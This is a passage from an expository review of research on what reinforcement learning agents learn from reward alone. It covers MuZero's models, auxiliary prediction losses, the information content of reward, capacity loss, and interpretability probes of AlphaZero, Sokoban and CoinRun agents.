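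The original MuZero avoids both problems because its dynamics network is deterministic. This doesn't necessarily stop it from planning in a noisy environment. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead. For the gear, such a model could predict a hidden state worth 8.0 that represents neither a fast gear nor a slow one.

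In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. In simulated robot control, it clearly helped a MuZero-style agent with a humanoid body but made less difference with a dog's body.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar actions

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on agents with deterministic models in deterministic environments, so any errors they made were not caused by randomness in the environment. There were 30 agents for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 for a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout.

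To test a model, He and colleagues started from a state the agent had visited and chose a sequence of h actions. They added up the discounted rewards that the sequence earned in the real environment, did the same with the rewards the model predicted, and took the difference:

| Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γ^k · r_{t+k} − Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γ^k · r̂_{t+k} |.

Here r̂ is the predicted reward. For a policy, the measure is the absolute value of the average signed difference over the sequences the policy would produce. The test doesn't use the value network, which could otherwise mask the model's errors.

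When the models evaluated the agents' own policies, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had collected their data.

He and colleagues then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The model's predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and this pattern seemed to grow clearer with training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about policies the same agent adopted later. An agent can't find a better policy by planning unless its model predicts that the policy is better.

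They also tested how useful the models were for planning by replacing the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the model itself. When the search began with no preference among actions, the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less than the true simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

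MuZero plans before every move, yet in these games its model was reliable mainly for behaviour close to its own. This is evidence that planning alone doesn't give an agent general knowledge of its world. The result is consistent with the theorem about agents competent at many goals, since MuZero has only one reward here.

The result is weaker evidence about reward in particular, because most learned models do badly on data unlike their training data, and He and colleagues didn't run the same tests on a model trained to predict observations. They suspect that such a model would generalise better when data is scarce. Go is also an exception, since MuZero's model there supported searches far longer than those in training. This may be because almost any stone can affect who wins, so a model that predicts the winner has to track most of the board.

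### Decoding the hidden states

The test by He and colleagues can't detect knowledge that is irrelevant to reward. One way to look for such knowledge is to train a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the screen from a hidden state. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder on a MuZero agent's hidden states. They blocked the decoder's training signal from reaching the agent so that training the decoder wouldn't change those states.

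In the game Chaser, the hidden state for the current screen contained the precise position of the player's character, but the state the model predicted five steps ahead did not. An agent also trained to reconstruct the screen kept track of the character over several steps. The comparison is visual and covers only two games, but it suggests that plain MuZero loses more than irrelevant detail, since the character's position surely matters for the score. Anand and colleagues conclude that in complex environments it may be hard to learn even the task-relevant dynamics from reward alone.

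Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined a wider range of games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained the decoder and the agent together, so their reconstructions show what the hidden states can hold when training rewards reconstruction. In the board games, the decoder recovered the stones accurately from familiar positions. The stones stayed recognisable for several predicted moves but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred, and the ball in Breakout was missing. The hidden state may still have contained the ball, because leaving out something that covers only a few pixels adds little to the decoder's error.

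Adding the decoder made no consistent difference to how well the agents played, which is roughly what value equivalence predicts. The score rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman and fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout.

MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game. In one Gomoku search tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded board was blurry, but the predicted value still showed Black winning. Across 500 games, predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues had trained MuZero to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, so the model learned that the result was settled but not what the board should look like afterwards.

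Guei and colleagues also help to explain why MuZero plays well with a faulty model. In Go, MuZero overestimates some future values and underestimates others, and these errors partly cancel when the search averages them. Strong play is therefore only weak evidence that the model is accurate. Larger searches continued to improve play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

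### Adding a prediction loss

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adds a consistency loss to MuZero. This loss trains the model to predict, after each action, the hidden state that the representation network computes from the next real observation. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero averaged 190% of the human score across 26 Atari games, with a median of 116%. It was the first agent to beat humans on both measures with so little data. EfficientZero also made other changes to MuZero, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the consistency loss. Voelcker and colleagues found that a similar loss was necessary for more than trivial performance on their humanoid tasks.

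Anand and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. Each agent trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels it hadn't seen. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a value-equivalent model but doesn't plan | 0.45 |
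| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the agent to tell which frames follow the current one, and the self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own later hidden states. The contrastive agent matched plain MuZero's final score with a third of the data. Learning a value-equivalent model helped Q-learning even without planning, which supports He and colleagues' suggestion that much of the model's benefit comes from better internal representations.

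An auxiliary loss barely helped with only ten training levels, but it helped a great deal with 100 or more. Even among agents that did equally well on the training levels, those with an auxiliary loss generally did better on new ones. This is some evidence that prediction helps agents learn variables that carry over to new situations.

But the ranking doesn't fit a simple version of this account well. Reconstruction requires the agent to preserve the most information about its observations, yet it helped least. The self-predictive loss helped most, although it would let an agent ignore the gear's temperature. The results show that reward alone was a poor training signal in these games, but not that the better agents had learned the natural latents of their observations.

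Procgen changes the level and keeps the reward largely the same. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a more distinctive prediction about the opposite case, in which the world stays the same and the reward changes, because natural abstractions are supposed to be useful for many goals. Anand and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and then gave them new ones, first without further training and then with 10 million steps of it. The success rates were:

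| Tasks in training | Stage | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 10 | New tasks, no further training | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | New tasks, after further training | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Training tasks | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| 45 | New tasks, no further training | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 | New tasks, after further training | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference before further training. Afterwards, the agents that used reconstruction reached somewhat higher success rates, but they did no better when Anand and colleagues counted failures over the whole period of learning. Agents with and without reconstruction both learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, so some knowledge transferred.

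Anand and colleagues suggest that training on reward may make a model focus too much on features that matter for the old tasks. If that were the main obstacle, reconstruction should have helped more than it did, although it used the same recordings, so the agent could not learn from it about situations that never arose in the old tasks. They also suggest that the hardest part may be discovering what the new task rewards. In that case, Meta-World is a poor test of the hypothesis, because an agent could represent every relevant variable and still fail until it learned which ones earn reward in the new task.

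## How much information reward carries

One explanation of why prediction losses helped MuZero is that reward carries very little information. Reward bandwidth is the amount of information that reward carries, in bits per step or per episode.

### Counting the bits

Suppose an agent's only reward is the result of each episode, which it wins with probability p. The reward bandwidth is then the entropy of the result:

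H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A reward that only records a win or a loss gives the agent at most 1 bit per episode, and it reaches that maximum when the agent wins half the time. An agent that wins 1% of its episodes gets about 0.08 bits from each on average, because it could have guessed that it would usually lose.

More frequent rewards can carry more information. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on 1% of its steps and 0 on the rest, an episode of a thousand steps carries up to about 80 bits, or fewer if some rewards help to predict others. Atari agents often train on 200 million frames, or roughly 930 hours of play. At 0.08 bits per frame, reward could supply 16 million bits. If the only reward were the result of each ten-minute game, it could supply at most about 5,600 bits, or one per game.

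A learner that trains on prediction sees the right answer, whereas a learner that trains on reward may find out only whether its own answer was right. If the learner gave the right answer probability p, seeing it conveys −log₂ p bits:

| Chance of answering correctly | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
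| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

Reward therefore carries least when the agent almost never succeeds, which is where an agent starting from scratch on a hard task begins.

The raw size of an observation can greatly overstate its entropy, and so how much more information it carries than reward. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 169,344 bits to store, but most of a video frame repeats the previous one, so a good model can predict most of it. Some of the rest is noise, which even a perfect model can't predict or learn from.

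The gear in the earlier example is either slow or fast and either cold or hot, and its controller pushes or waits at random. If each of its two sensors sends an eight-bit number, the raw data is 16 bits per step. An untrained predictor that gives even odds to each speed and each temperature has a log loss of 2 bits per step, while the best possible predictor has a log loss of 1.19 bits. Learning can lower the loss only by the difference, 0.81 bits per step.

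The reward in that example is 1 whenever the gear is fast, so it carries exactly as much information as the speed sensor. It carries no information about temperature, and higher bandwidth wouldn't change that unless the extra reward depended on temperature.

### From LeCun's cake to language models

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, made this kind of comparison famous in 2016. In his conference keynote *Predictive Learning*, he argued that machines need to learn predictive models of the world from raw data. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* describes his analogy, in which intelligence is a cake, learning without labels is the bulk of it, learning from labels is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

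His slides from the following January, *A Path to AI* (2017), give figures for each layer: a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in learning from labels, and millions per sample in predicting observations such as video frames. LeCun (2019) kept this scheme but renamed the bulk of the cake "self-supervised" learning. The millions look like raw data sizes, and he warns in the 2017 slides that these bits are unreliable.

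The slides also quote an older argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain must set about 100,000 synapses per second. Only the senses supply data at anything like that rate. LeCun concluded that predicting a value function is not enough.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the argument to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and a well-trained model's predictions from the preceding text reduce it to about 3. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, before it receives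 one bit for success or failure.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. His best guess is that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of what a model learns rather than the depth. He points out that DeepMind's early Atari agents usually had more difficulty learning a second game after training on a first, and that DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe. The Atari result is the better evidence, because a network trained only to predict Go games couldn't play tic-tac-toe either, however many bits it received.

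An agent trained on reward alone still gets some of its information from elsewhere. It may therefore be able to learn the general abstractions that the natural abstraction hypothesis describes, even if they take many bits to specify and reward carries few.

### What a policy gradient writes into the weights

A policy gradient algorithm makes an action more probable if a high return followed it. In the simplest version, the change to the network's parameters θ after an episode is

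Δθ = α · G · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

Here α is the step size, G is the return, and each gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a_t more probable in state s_t. The return is a single number, but the sum has one component for every parameter and depends on every state and action in the episode. A win that carries one bit of information can therefore cause an update that carries far more than one bit about what the agent saw.

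Even a reward that carries no information changes an agent's weights. Suppose every episode gives a reward of exactly 1, so the bandwidth is zero. The agent still strengthens whatever it did in the states it visited, and its weights afterwards contain some information about those states. So the number of reward bits doesn't limit how much information the weights can hold about the environment.

But this information has no systematic direction. For any state s, averaging over the actions the policy might take gives

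E[∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)] = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · ∇_θ π_θ(a|s) / π_θ(a|s) = ∇_θ Σ_a π_θ(a|s) = ∇_θ 1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to one, so making one action more probable makes others less so. If the return doesn't depend on the action, the changes cancel out on average. The average is still zero after multiplying by any function b(s) of the state alone, so an algorithm can subtract such a baseline from the return without changing the expected update. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues use this form in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), with the value function as the baseline:

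E[ (Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ].

On average, the only part of the return that affects the policy update is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

Suppose the gear's controller has one parameter that sets how often it pushes a hot gear and another for a cold gear, and that it starts by pushing half the time in both cases. With the usual way of turning a parameter into a probability, the gradient is +0.5 after a push and −0.5 after a wait. If a push always returns 1 and a wait returns 0, the average update is

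0.5 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0 × −0.5) = 0.25

For a given step size, the parameters for the two temperatures rise at the same average rate, so the controller does not learn to treat hot and cold gears differently. If both actions returned 1, the average update would be zero for both parameters.

An average of zero still allows random drift, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. The network may also encode temperature as a by-product of computing something that does affect reward. The identity implies only that training doesn't systematically favour encoding temperature. This lack of systematic pressure is a better reason than low bandwidth to doubt that reward alone produces general abstractions, because it applies however many bits the reward carries.

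A similar distinction can also count in favour of reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which describes itself as speculative, replies to Ord and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had made much the same argument. It proposes that reward bits are few but all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits from predicting text are irrelevant to the task and act as noise. This would explain how reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model in as few as ten training steps. "All" is too strong, since an agent can win by luck, but the general point seems right.

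According to the reply, the bandwidth argument does hold for agents that start from scratch, because they have to learn far more than a small correction. The reply gives this as a possible reason why such agents needed so much experience and why larger networks helped them so little.

### Denser targets from learned values

Many agents make better use of scarce reward by learning values from other values. Q-learning, for example, applies the Bellman update to one observed step at a time, assuming that the best action will follow. The training target for an action value is

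r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′,a′).

Once the hiker has learned the value of a spot two steps from camp, that estimate provides a target for a spot three steps away. A walk of a hundred steps then supplies a hundred different targets, although only the last step earns a reward.

These targets also carry some information about how the environment works, because they depend on which state came next. But, like a value-equivalent model, they carry it only through value. If the agent has not yet found the reward at camp and all its estimates are zero, every target is zero too and carries no such information.

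### When reward is scarce

Learned targets keep changing as the agent improves. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) show that a network can gradually lose its ability to fit new targets, which they call capacity loss. They first demonstrated this without reinforcement learning, by training a network to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then those of another, and so on for 30 rounds. Small networks got worse at fitting new targets with each round, while networks with around a million parameters got better. They also trained saved copies of Atari agents to fit random targets, and in most games the copies from later in training fit them modestly worse.

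They also measured feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's last hidden layer varies from state to state. To calculate it, they recorded the layer's activations for n states as the rows of a matrix Φ, then counted the singular values of Φ/√n above a small threshold. Each singular value measures how strongly the rows vary along one direction. If the rank is very low, the layer barely distinguishes one state from another.

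Rank depended on how much reward was available. It was higher in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to survive a long sequence of obstacles to earn any. In games with scarce reward, some agents' features collapsed almost completely. In games where Rainbow, a standard agent, scored below humans, the runs with low rank reached less than half the average human score. One agent playing a version of Pong with fewer rewards learned nothing until its rank recovered.

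A simplified model helps to explain the collapse. Suppose that the agent never receives a reward and that a very large number of value estimates, each with fixed random weights, share the same features. The features then follow

Φ_t = e^{−t(I − γP)} Φ_0,

where Φ_0 is the initial features, P contains the probabilities of moving between states, I is the identity matrix and t is training time. All the features decay to zero, because zero is the only value that equals its own discounted forecast.

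The formula also implies that some features last longer than others, though Lyle and colleagues don't discuss this. With γ = 0.9, a feature that records the gear's temperature, which stays the same nine times in ten, keeps about 25% of its size after five units of training time. A feature that records a jitter redrawn at every step keeps less than 1%. Variables that persist, and so might be natural latents between past and future, have features that shrink more slowly but still eventually disappear. Real networks don't meet the formula's assumptions of infinitely many value estimates and features that can change independently for each state.

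Lyle and colleagues tried to prevent the decay by giving the network ten extra outputs and training them to match scaled-up copies of their initial values. This improved Rainbow's results on balance across 57 Atari games, although it slowed progress in a few, such as Asteroids. It also let a simpler agent make progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where that agent had never scored.

The extra targets contain no information about reward or how the game works, so this improvement can't come from extra information about either. Giving the agent a fixed set of random features alongside its own wasn't enough to produce it. The extra outputs seem to have helped by keeping the whole network able to learn. Part of the harm from scarce reward is therefore damage to the network, which can prevent it from using informative rewards that arrive later.

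### Which extra signals help

If the main problem were a shortage of bits, the best remedy would be whichever auxiliary loss supplied the most of them. An agent called UNREAL, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2016, is evidence against this. They started with a model-free agent that used a policy gradient and a learned value function, and added three auxiliary tasks:

- Pixel control divides the screen into 400 cells and trains the agent to estimate how much it could change the pixels in each.
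- Reward prediction trains it to predict the next reward from three recent frames.
- Value replay trains the value function again on recent experience.

"Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks" trained an agent to predict rewards, sampling rewarding and unrewarding moments equally often. If only 1% of moments bring a reward, this raises the entropy of "reward or no reward" from 0.08 bits to 1 bit per example, but it reuses rewards the agent has already received.

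On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and games, UNREAL raised the average score from 54% of the human level to 87%. It also reached the original agent's best score about ten times faster. Each of the three tasks helped by itself, and combinations helped more.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two other losses on three maze levels, retuning the settings for each. Reconstructing the whole image sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than using no auxiliary loss. Predicting how pixels would change worked better, and pixel control, in which the agent learns to control those changes, worked best. Reconstruction has by far the largest target in raw bits, but walls and floors in Labyrinth often shimmer, and the objects that give reward are rarely visible. The researchers suspect that the agent focused too much on irrelevant detail.

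The evidence from DreamerV3 points the other way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described this agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and again in *Nature* in 2025, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It encodes each observation x_t as a compact code z_t and keeps a running memory h_t. From these two it has to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward r_t and whether the episode continues, c_t:

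L_pred = −ln p(x_t|z_t,h_t) − ln p(r_t|z_t,h_t) − ln p(c_t|z_t,h_t).

Further losses train the memory to predict the next code and, with a tenth of the weight, train the codes to be predictable. These losses switch off once the mismatch falls below about 1.44 bits, which discourages the agent from making its codes predictable by removing information from them. The policy and value function then learn from sequences of codes that the model generates, without access to the images.

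Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of the agent on 14 tasks to test which signals shape the codes. In one, the networks that predict reward and value still learned to read the codes, but their training signal could not change them. In the other, the signal from reconstruction was blocked in the same way. Blocking reconstruction lowered performance much more, and they conclude that the agent's performance depends mainly on learning to model its observations. An agent can therefore earn high reward using variables that reward did little to shape.

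This is the most direct evidence here that prediction can supply information that reward doesn't, but it comes from an agent built around prediction. DreamerV3 learns its behaviour inside its own model, so poor codes degrade both its perception and the simulated experience it learns from. UNREAL learned from the real game and could do without reconstruction. MuZero also reached high scores without reconstruction, and *MuDreamer* (2024) aims to remove it from Dreamer on the grounds that it forces all the information in an observation through the hidden state.

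DreamerV3 also improved steadily as Hafner and colleagues enlarged it from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger versions needed less experience. That fits the suggestion that a shortage of bits kept earlier agents from benefiting from larger networks. But the reconstruction loss would train DreamerV3 to encode shimmering walls as well as the gear's temperature, and the test on 14 tasks measured scores, not which variables the codes contained.

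## What agents trained on reward alone have been found to represent

An agent's score measures how well it performs, but researchers have to look inside the network to find which variables it has learned. They have done this most often with language and image models, which share many concepts with people and with one another. But people wrote the text and took the photographs, so the models may share these concepts because they have all learned how humans divide up the world, whether or not the world is structured that way. Collecting more data is of limited help, because people also choose what to photograph and build cameras for the colours that human eyes can see.

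This objection mostly doesn't apply to an agent that learns a game by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) therefore studied a chess network that had never seen a human game. They also point out that image classifiers learn from labels, which impose human categories directly. Self-play removes both sources of agreement with human concepts, though some human influence remains. People invented chess, and AlphaZero's designers present the board as an eight-by-eight grid with a separate layer for each type of piece, so the network doesn't have to discover that bishops exist.

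### What a probe can detect

Most of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small model, often a classifier, that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they encode a given variable. The simplest kind is linear. If z is the list of activations in a layer, the probe's estimate of a concept c is

ĉ = w·z + b,

where the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. For concepts that take numerical values, McGrath and colleagues score the probe by

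r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

A high score on a linear probe means that a fact is easy to extract from a layer. The network can't add information about which pieces are under threat, because the board already determines that, but it can make the information easier to extract. A linear probe would fail on Wentworth's imaginary agent, which encrypts its inputs. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept itself from almost any layer.

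Even a simple probe needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same network before training. AlphaZero's input consists of 7,616 numbers and each of its layers has 16,384, so even an untrained network gives a probe many new combinations of the input, some of which will match the concept by chance.

Probes have two other limits. First, a network may encode a variable without using it, or the probe may have found a different variable that usually accompanies the one of interest. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as expected, although a large change may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play. The second limit is harder to remove, because a probe can only look for a concept that somebody has thought of. A network could therefore pass every test and still contain a great deal that no one would recognise.

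### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a value (its forecast of the result) and a probability for each move. It trains on games the system plays against itself, running 800 search simulations before each move. Training adjusts the value toward the game's actual result and the move probabilities toward those the search produces.

McGrath and colleagues probed all 20 layers of AlphaZero's network at many points during a million training steps. The concepts they tested included king safety, mobility and the other components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, as well as 116 more specific ones, such as forks and pins. They took the positions from 100,000 human games, so changes in AlphaZero's style of play couldn't affect the test.

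Early in training, probes for Stockfish's overall score were very inaccurate. They began to improve substantially after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts became easier to decode from around 32,000 steps. Since the same kind of probe failed on the early network, training must have produced the difference. A second run from a new random starting point gave very similar results.

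To connect the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Among the broader concepts, material was the first to predict the value output, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at around 32,000 steps. These results are correlations, but they link the concepts to the value output, which affects how AlphaZero plays.

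Some concepts became harder to decode in later layers. In a well-trained network, probes for threats and for the difference in piece counts were most accurate in early layers, and their accuracy then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these facts in further calculations, then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form. This fits the argument that the final layers need only what affects the choice of move and the forecast. It also means an agent can rely on an abstraction without keeping it through the last layer, so probing only that layer may miss it.

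In 12 of the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, the estimate was too favorable to White. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's search automatically looks deeper in the middle of an exchange, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate the capture. AlphaZero's network does need to anticipate it, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange. The two programs have the same goal and largely agree on what makes a position good, but their evaluations differ where one program's evaluation has to account for something that the other program's search handles.

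### What the chess results favour

The human concepts decoded from AlphaZero are good evidence against the view that machines learn recognisable abstractions only by copying people. They are weaker evidence for convergence in general, because AlphaZero and human players share the goal of winning, and king safety matters to any player with that goal. The theory of value equivalence already implies that agents with the same reward and adequate models share the optimal action values. The chess results go somewhat further, since AlphaZero and human players also share some intermediate steps. But they don't show that an agent with a different goal on the same board, such as arranging the pieces in a pretty pattern, would have learned about king safety.

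AlphaZero also doesn't strictly train on reward alone. Its designers give its search the rules of chess, and the search produces the targets for the move probabilities. Each target therefore reflects the consequences of many possible moves, including ones never played. McGrath and colleagues found that the network encodes whether the opponent threatens checkmate, and they attribute its ability to look at least one move ahead to this training. MuZero would be a cleaner test because it has to learn its own model.

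In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They extracted candidates from the network's internal representations without deciding beforehand what to look for, and selected those that were new to human chess and teachable. They then taught the selected concepts to four grandmasters, measured what the grandmasters learned, and concluded that people could learn the new knowledge.

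This counts against the strong claim that different minds end up with approximately the same concepts, since strong players had studied chess for centuries and still lacked some of AlphaZero's. The subset claim allows for this, because it lets each mind learn a different part of a common set. The grandmasters' progress shows that people can learn at least some of the missing concepts, which supports the learnability claim that a general-purpose mind can acquire them from suitable examples. But Schut and colleagues selected concepts for teachability, so their results don't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn, which is what matters most for the hypothesis. The McGrath results are therefore better evidence for convergence.

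### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. The game therefore rewards thinking ahead, which makes it a good place to look for planning in a model-free agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in an agent called DRC, trained on 250 million steps of play. DRC has no search procedure and isn't trained to predict the next state, but it has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

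Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track two variables for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each variable can be one of four directions or "never". The values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. A probe given only the 32 activations at one square predicted both variables far better than a probe given the raw contents of that square. Adding the neighbouring squares helped the raw-input probe a lot but the activation probe hardly at all, so the agent seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

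The decoded arrows usually form connected routes across the board from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better.

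They also changed the plans directly. A linear probe has one list of weights for each value of the variable, and adding the list w_k to the activations g at a square should make the agent treat that square as having value k:

g′ = g + w_k.

They built levels with a short and a long solution, added "never" along the short route and added an arrow pointing down the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The success rates were:

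| What the intervention redirected | Layer | Probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors do much better than random vectors, though random ones succeed surprisingly often, presumably because many disturbances on the short route can divert the agent from it. The random vectors' results also varied widely from one set to another. The AlphaZero study didn't test whether the agent uses what the probe decodes, and this result makes it hard to dismiss the decoded plans as by-products. Bush and colleagues also checked the agent after every million of its first 50 million training steps. Versions with more decodable plans tended to gain more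 from extra computation time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that a network of this type contains a plan, which affects its behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. Their network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more rounds of computation before it commits to a plan, and they show that training encourages this pacing. They also got the trained network to work on puzzles much larger than any it had trained on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism in more detail, in terms of channels (grids of activations) that hold the paths and kernels (small blocks of weights) that extend them.

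So a model-free agent can learn to represent the future without a prediction loss, but it is less clear how much of a world model this amounts to. The probes decode what the agent will do and where that will move the boxes, whereas a full world model would cover any action the agent might take. Still, the agent could hardly produce workable routes without some information about how boxes move. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, intervening on a few squares also led the agent to form a different plan, so this information extends beyond the moves it would normally make.

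The variables are also easy for a person to understand, which is mild evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts about actions will match human ones poorly. But the network's memory has a place for every square, which makes such concepts more likely. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

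Experiments in Sokoban can't show what an agent trained on reward leaves out of its representations. Nearly everything on the board affects whether the level is solvable, so representing all of it helps the agent earn reward.

### Varied levels and interpretable features

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level generated by a program, avoids saws and moving enemies, and receives a single reward for reaching a coin at the end. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a model-free agent on about two billion steps of the game and examined how its network responds to each image. In the third of the network's five main layers, they found features that detect coins, saws, enemies and platforms, and they could trace how each feature raised or lowered the agent's forecast of success.

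They tested this by editing the weights to blind the agent to saws. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the edited agent still had other ways of detecting saws. This is weak evidence against Charlie Steiner's argument that a network with one way to solve a problem has little reason to learn a second.

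The interpretable features appeared only when the agent trained on many game levels. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if its training environment varies enough at that level, and doesn't otherwise. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the interpretable features detect objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earliest layers seem mostly to contain memorised arrangements of colour.

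To test the idea, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
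| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of their training levels and earned almost the same reward in training, but they had learned very different things. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, using irrelevant background objects as landmarks. If a background object always appears ten steps before the coin, it predicts the return as well as the coin does. Such landmarks stop working with 100,000 levels, because the coins, saws and enemies are what the levels have in common.

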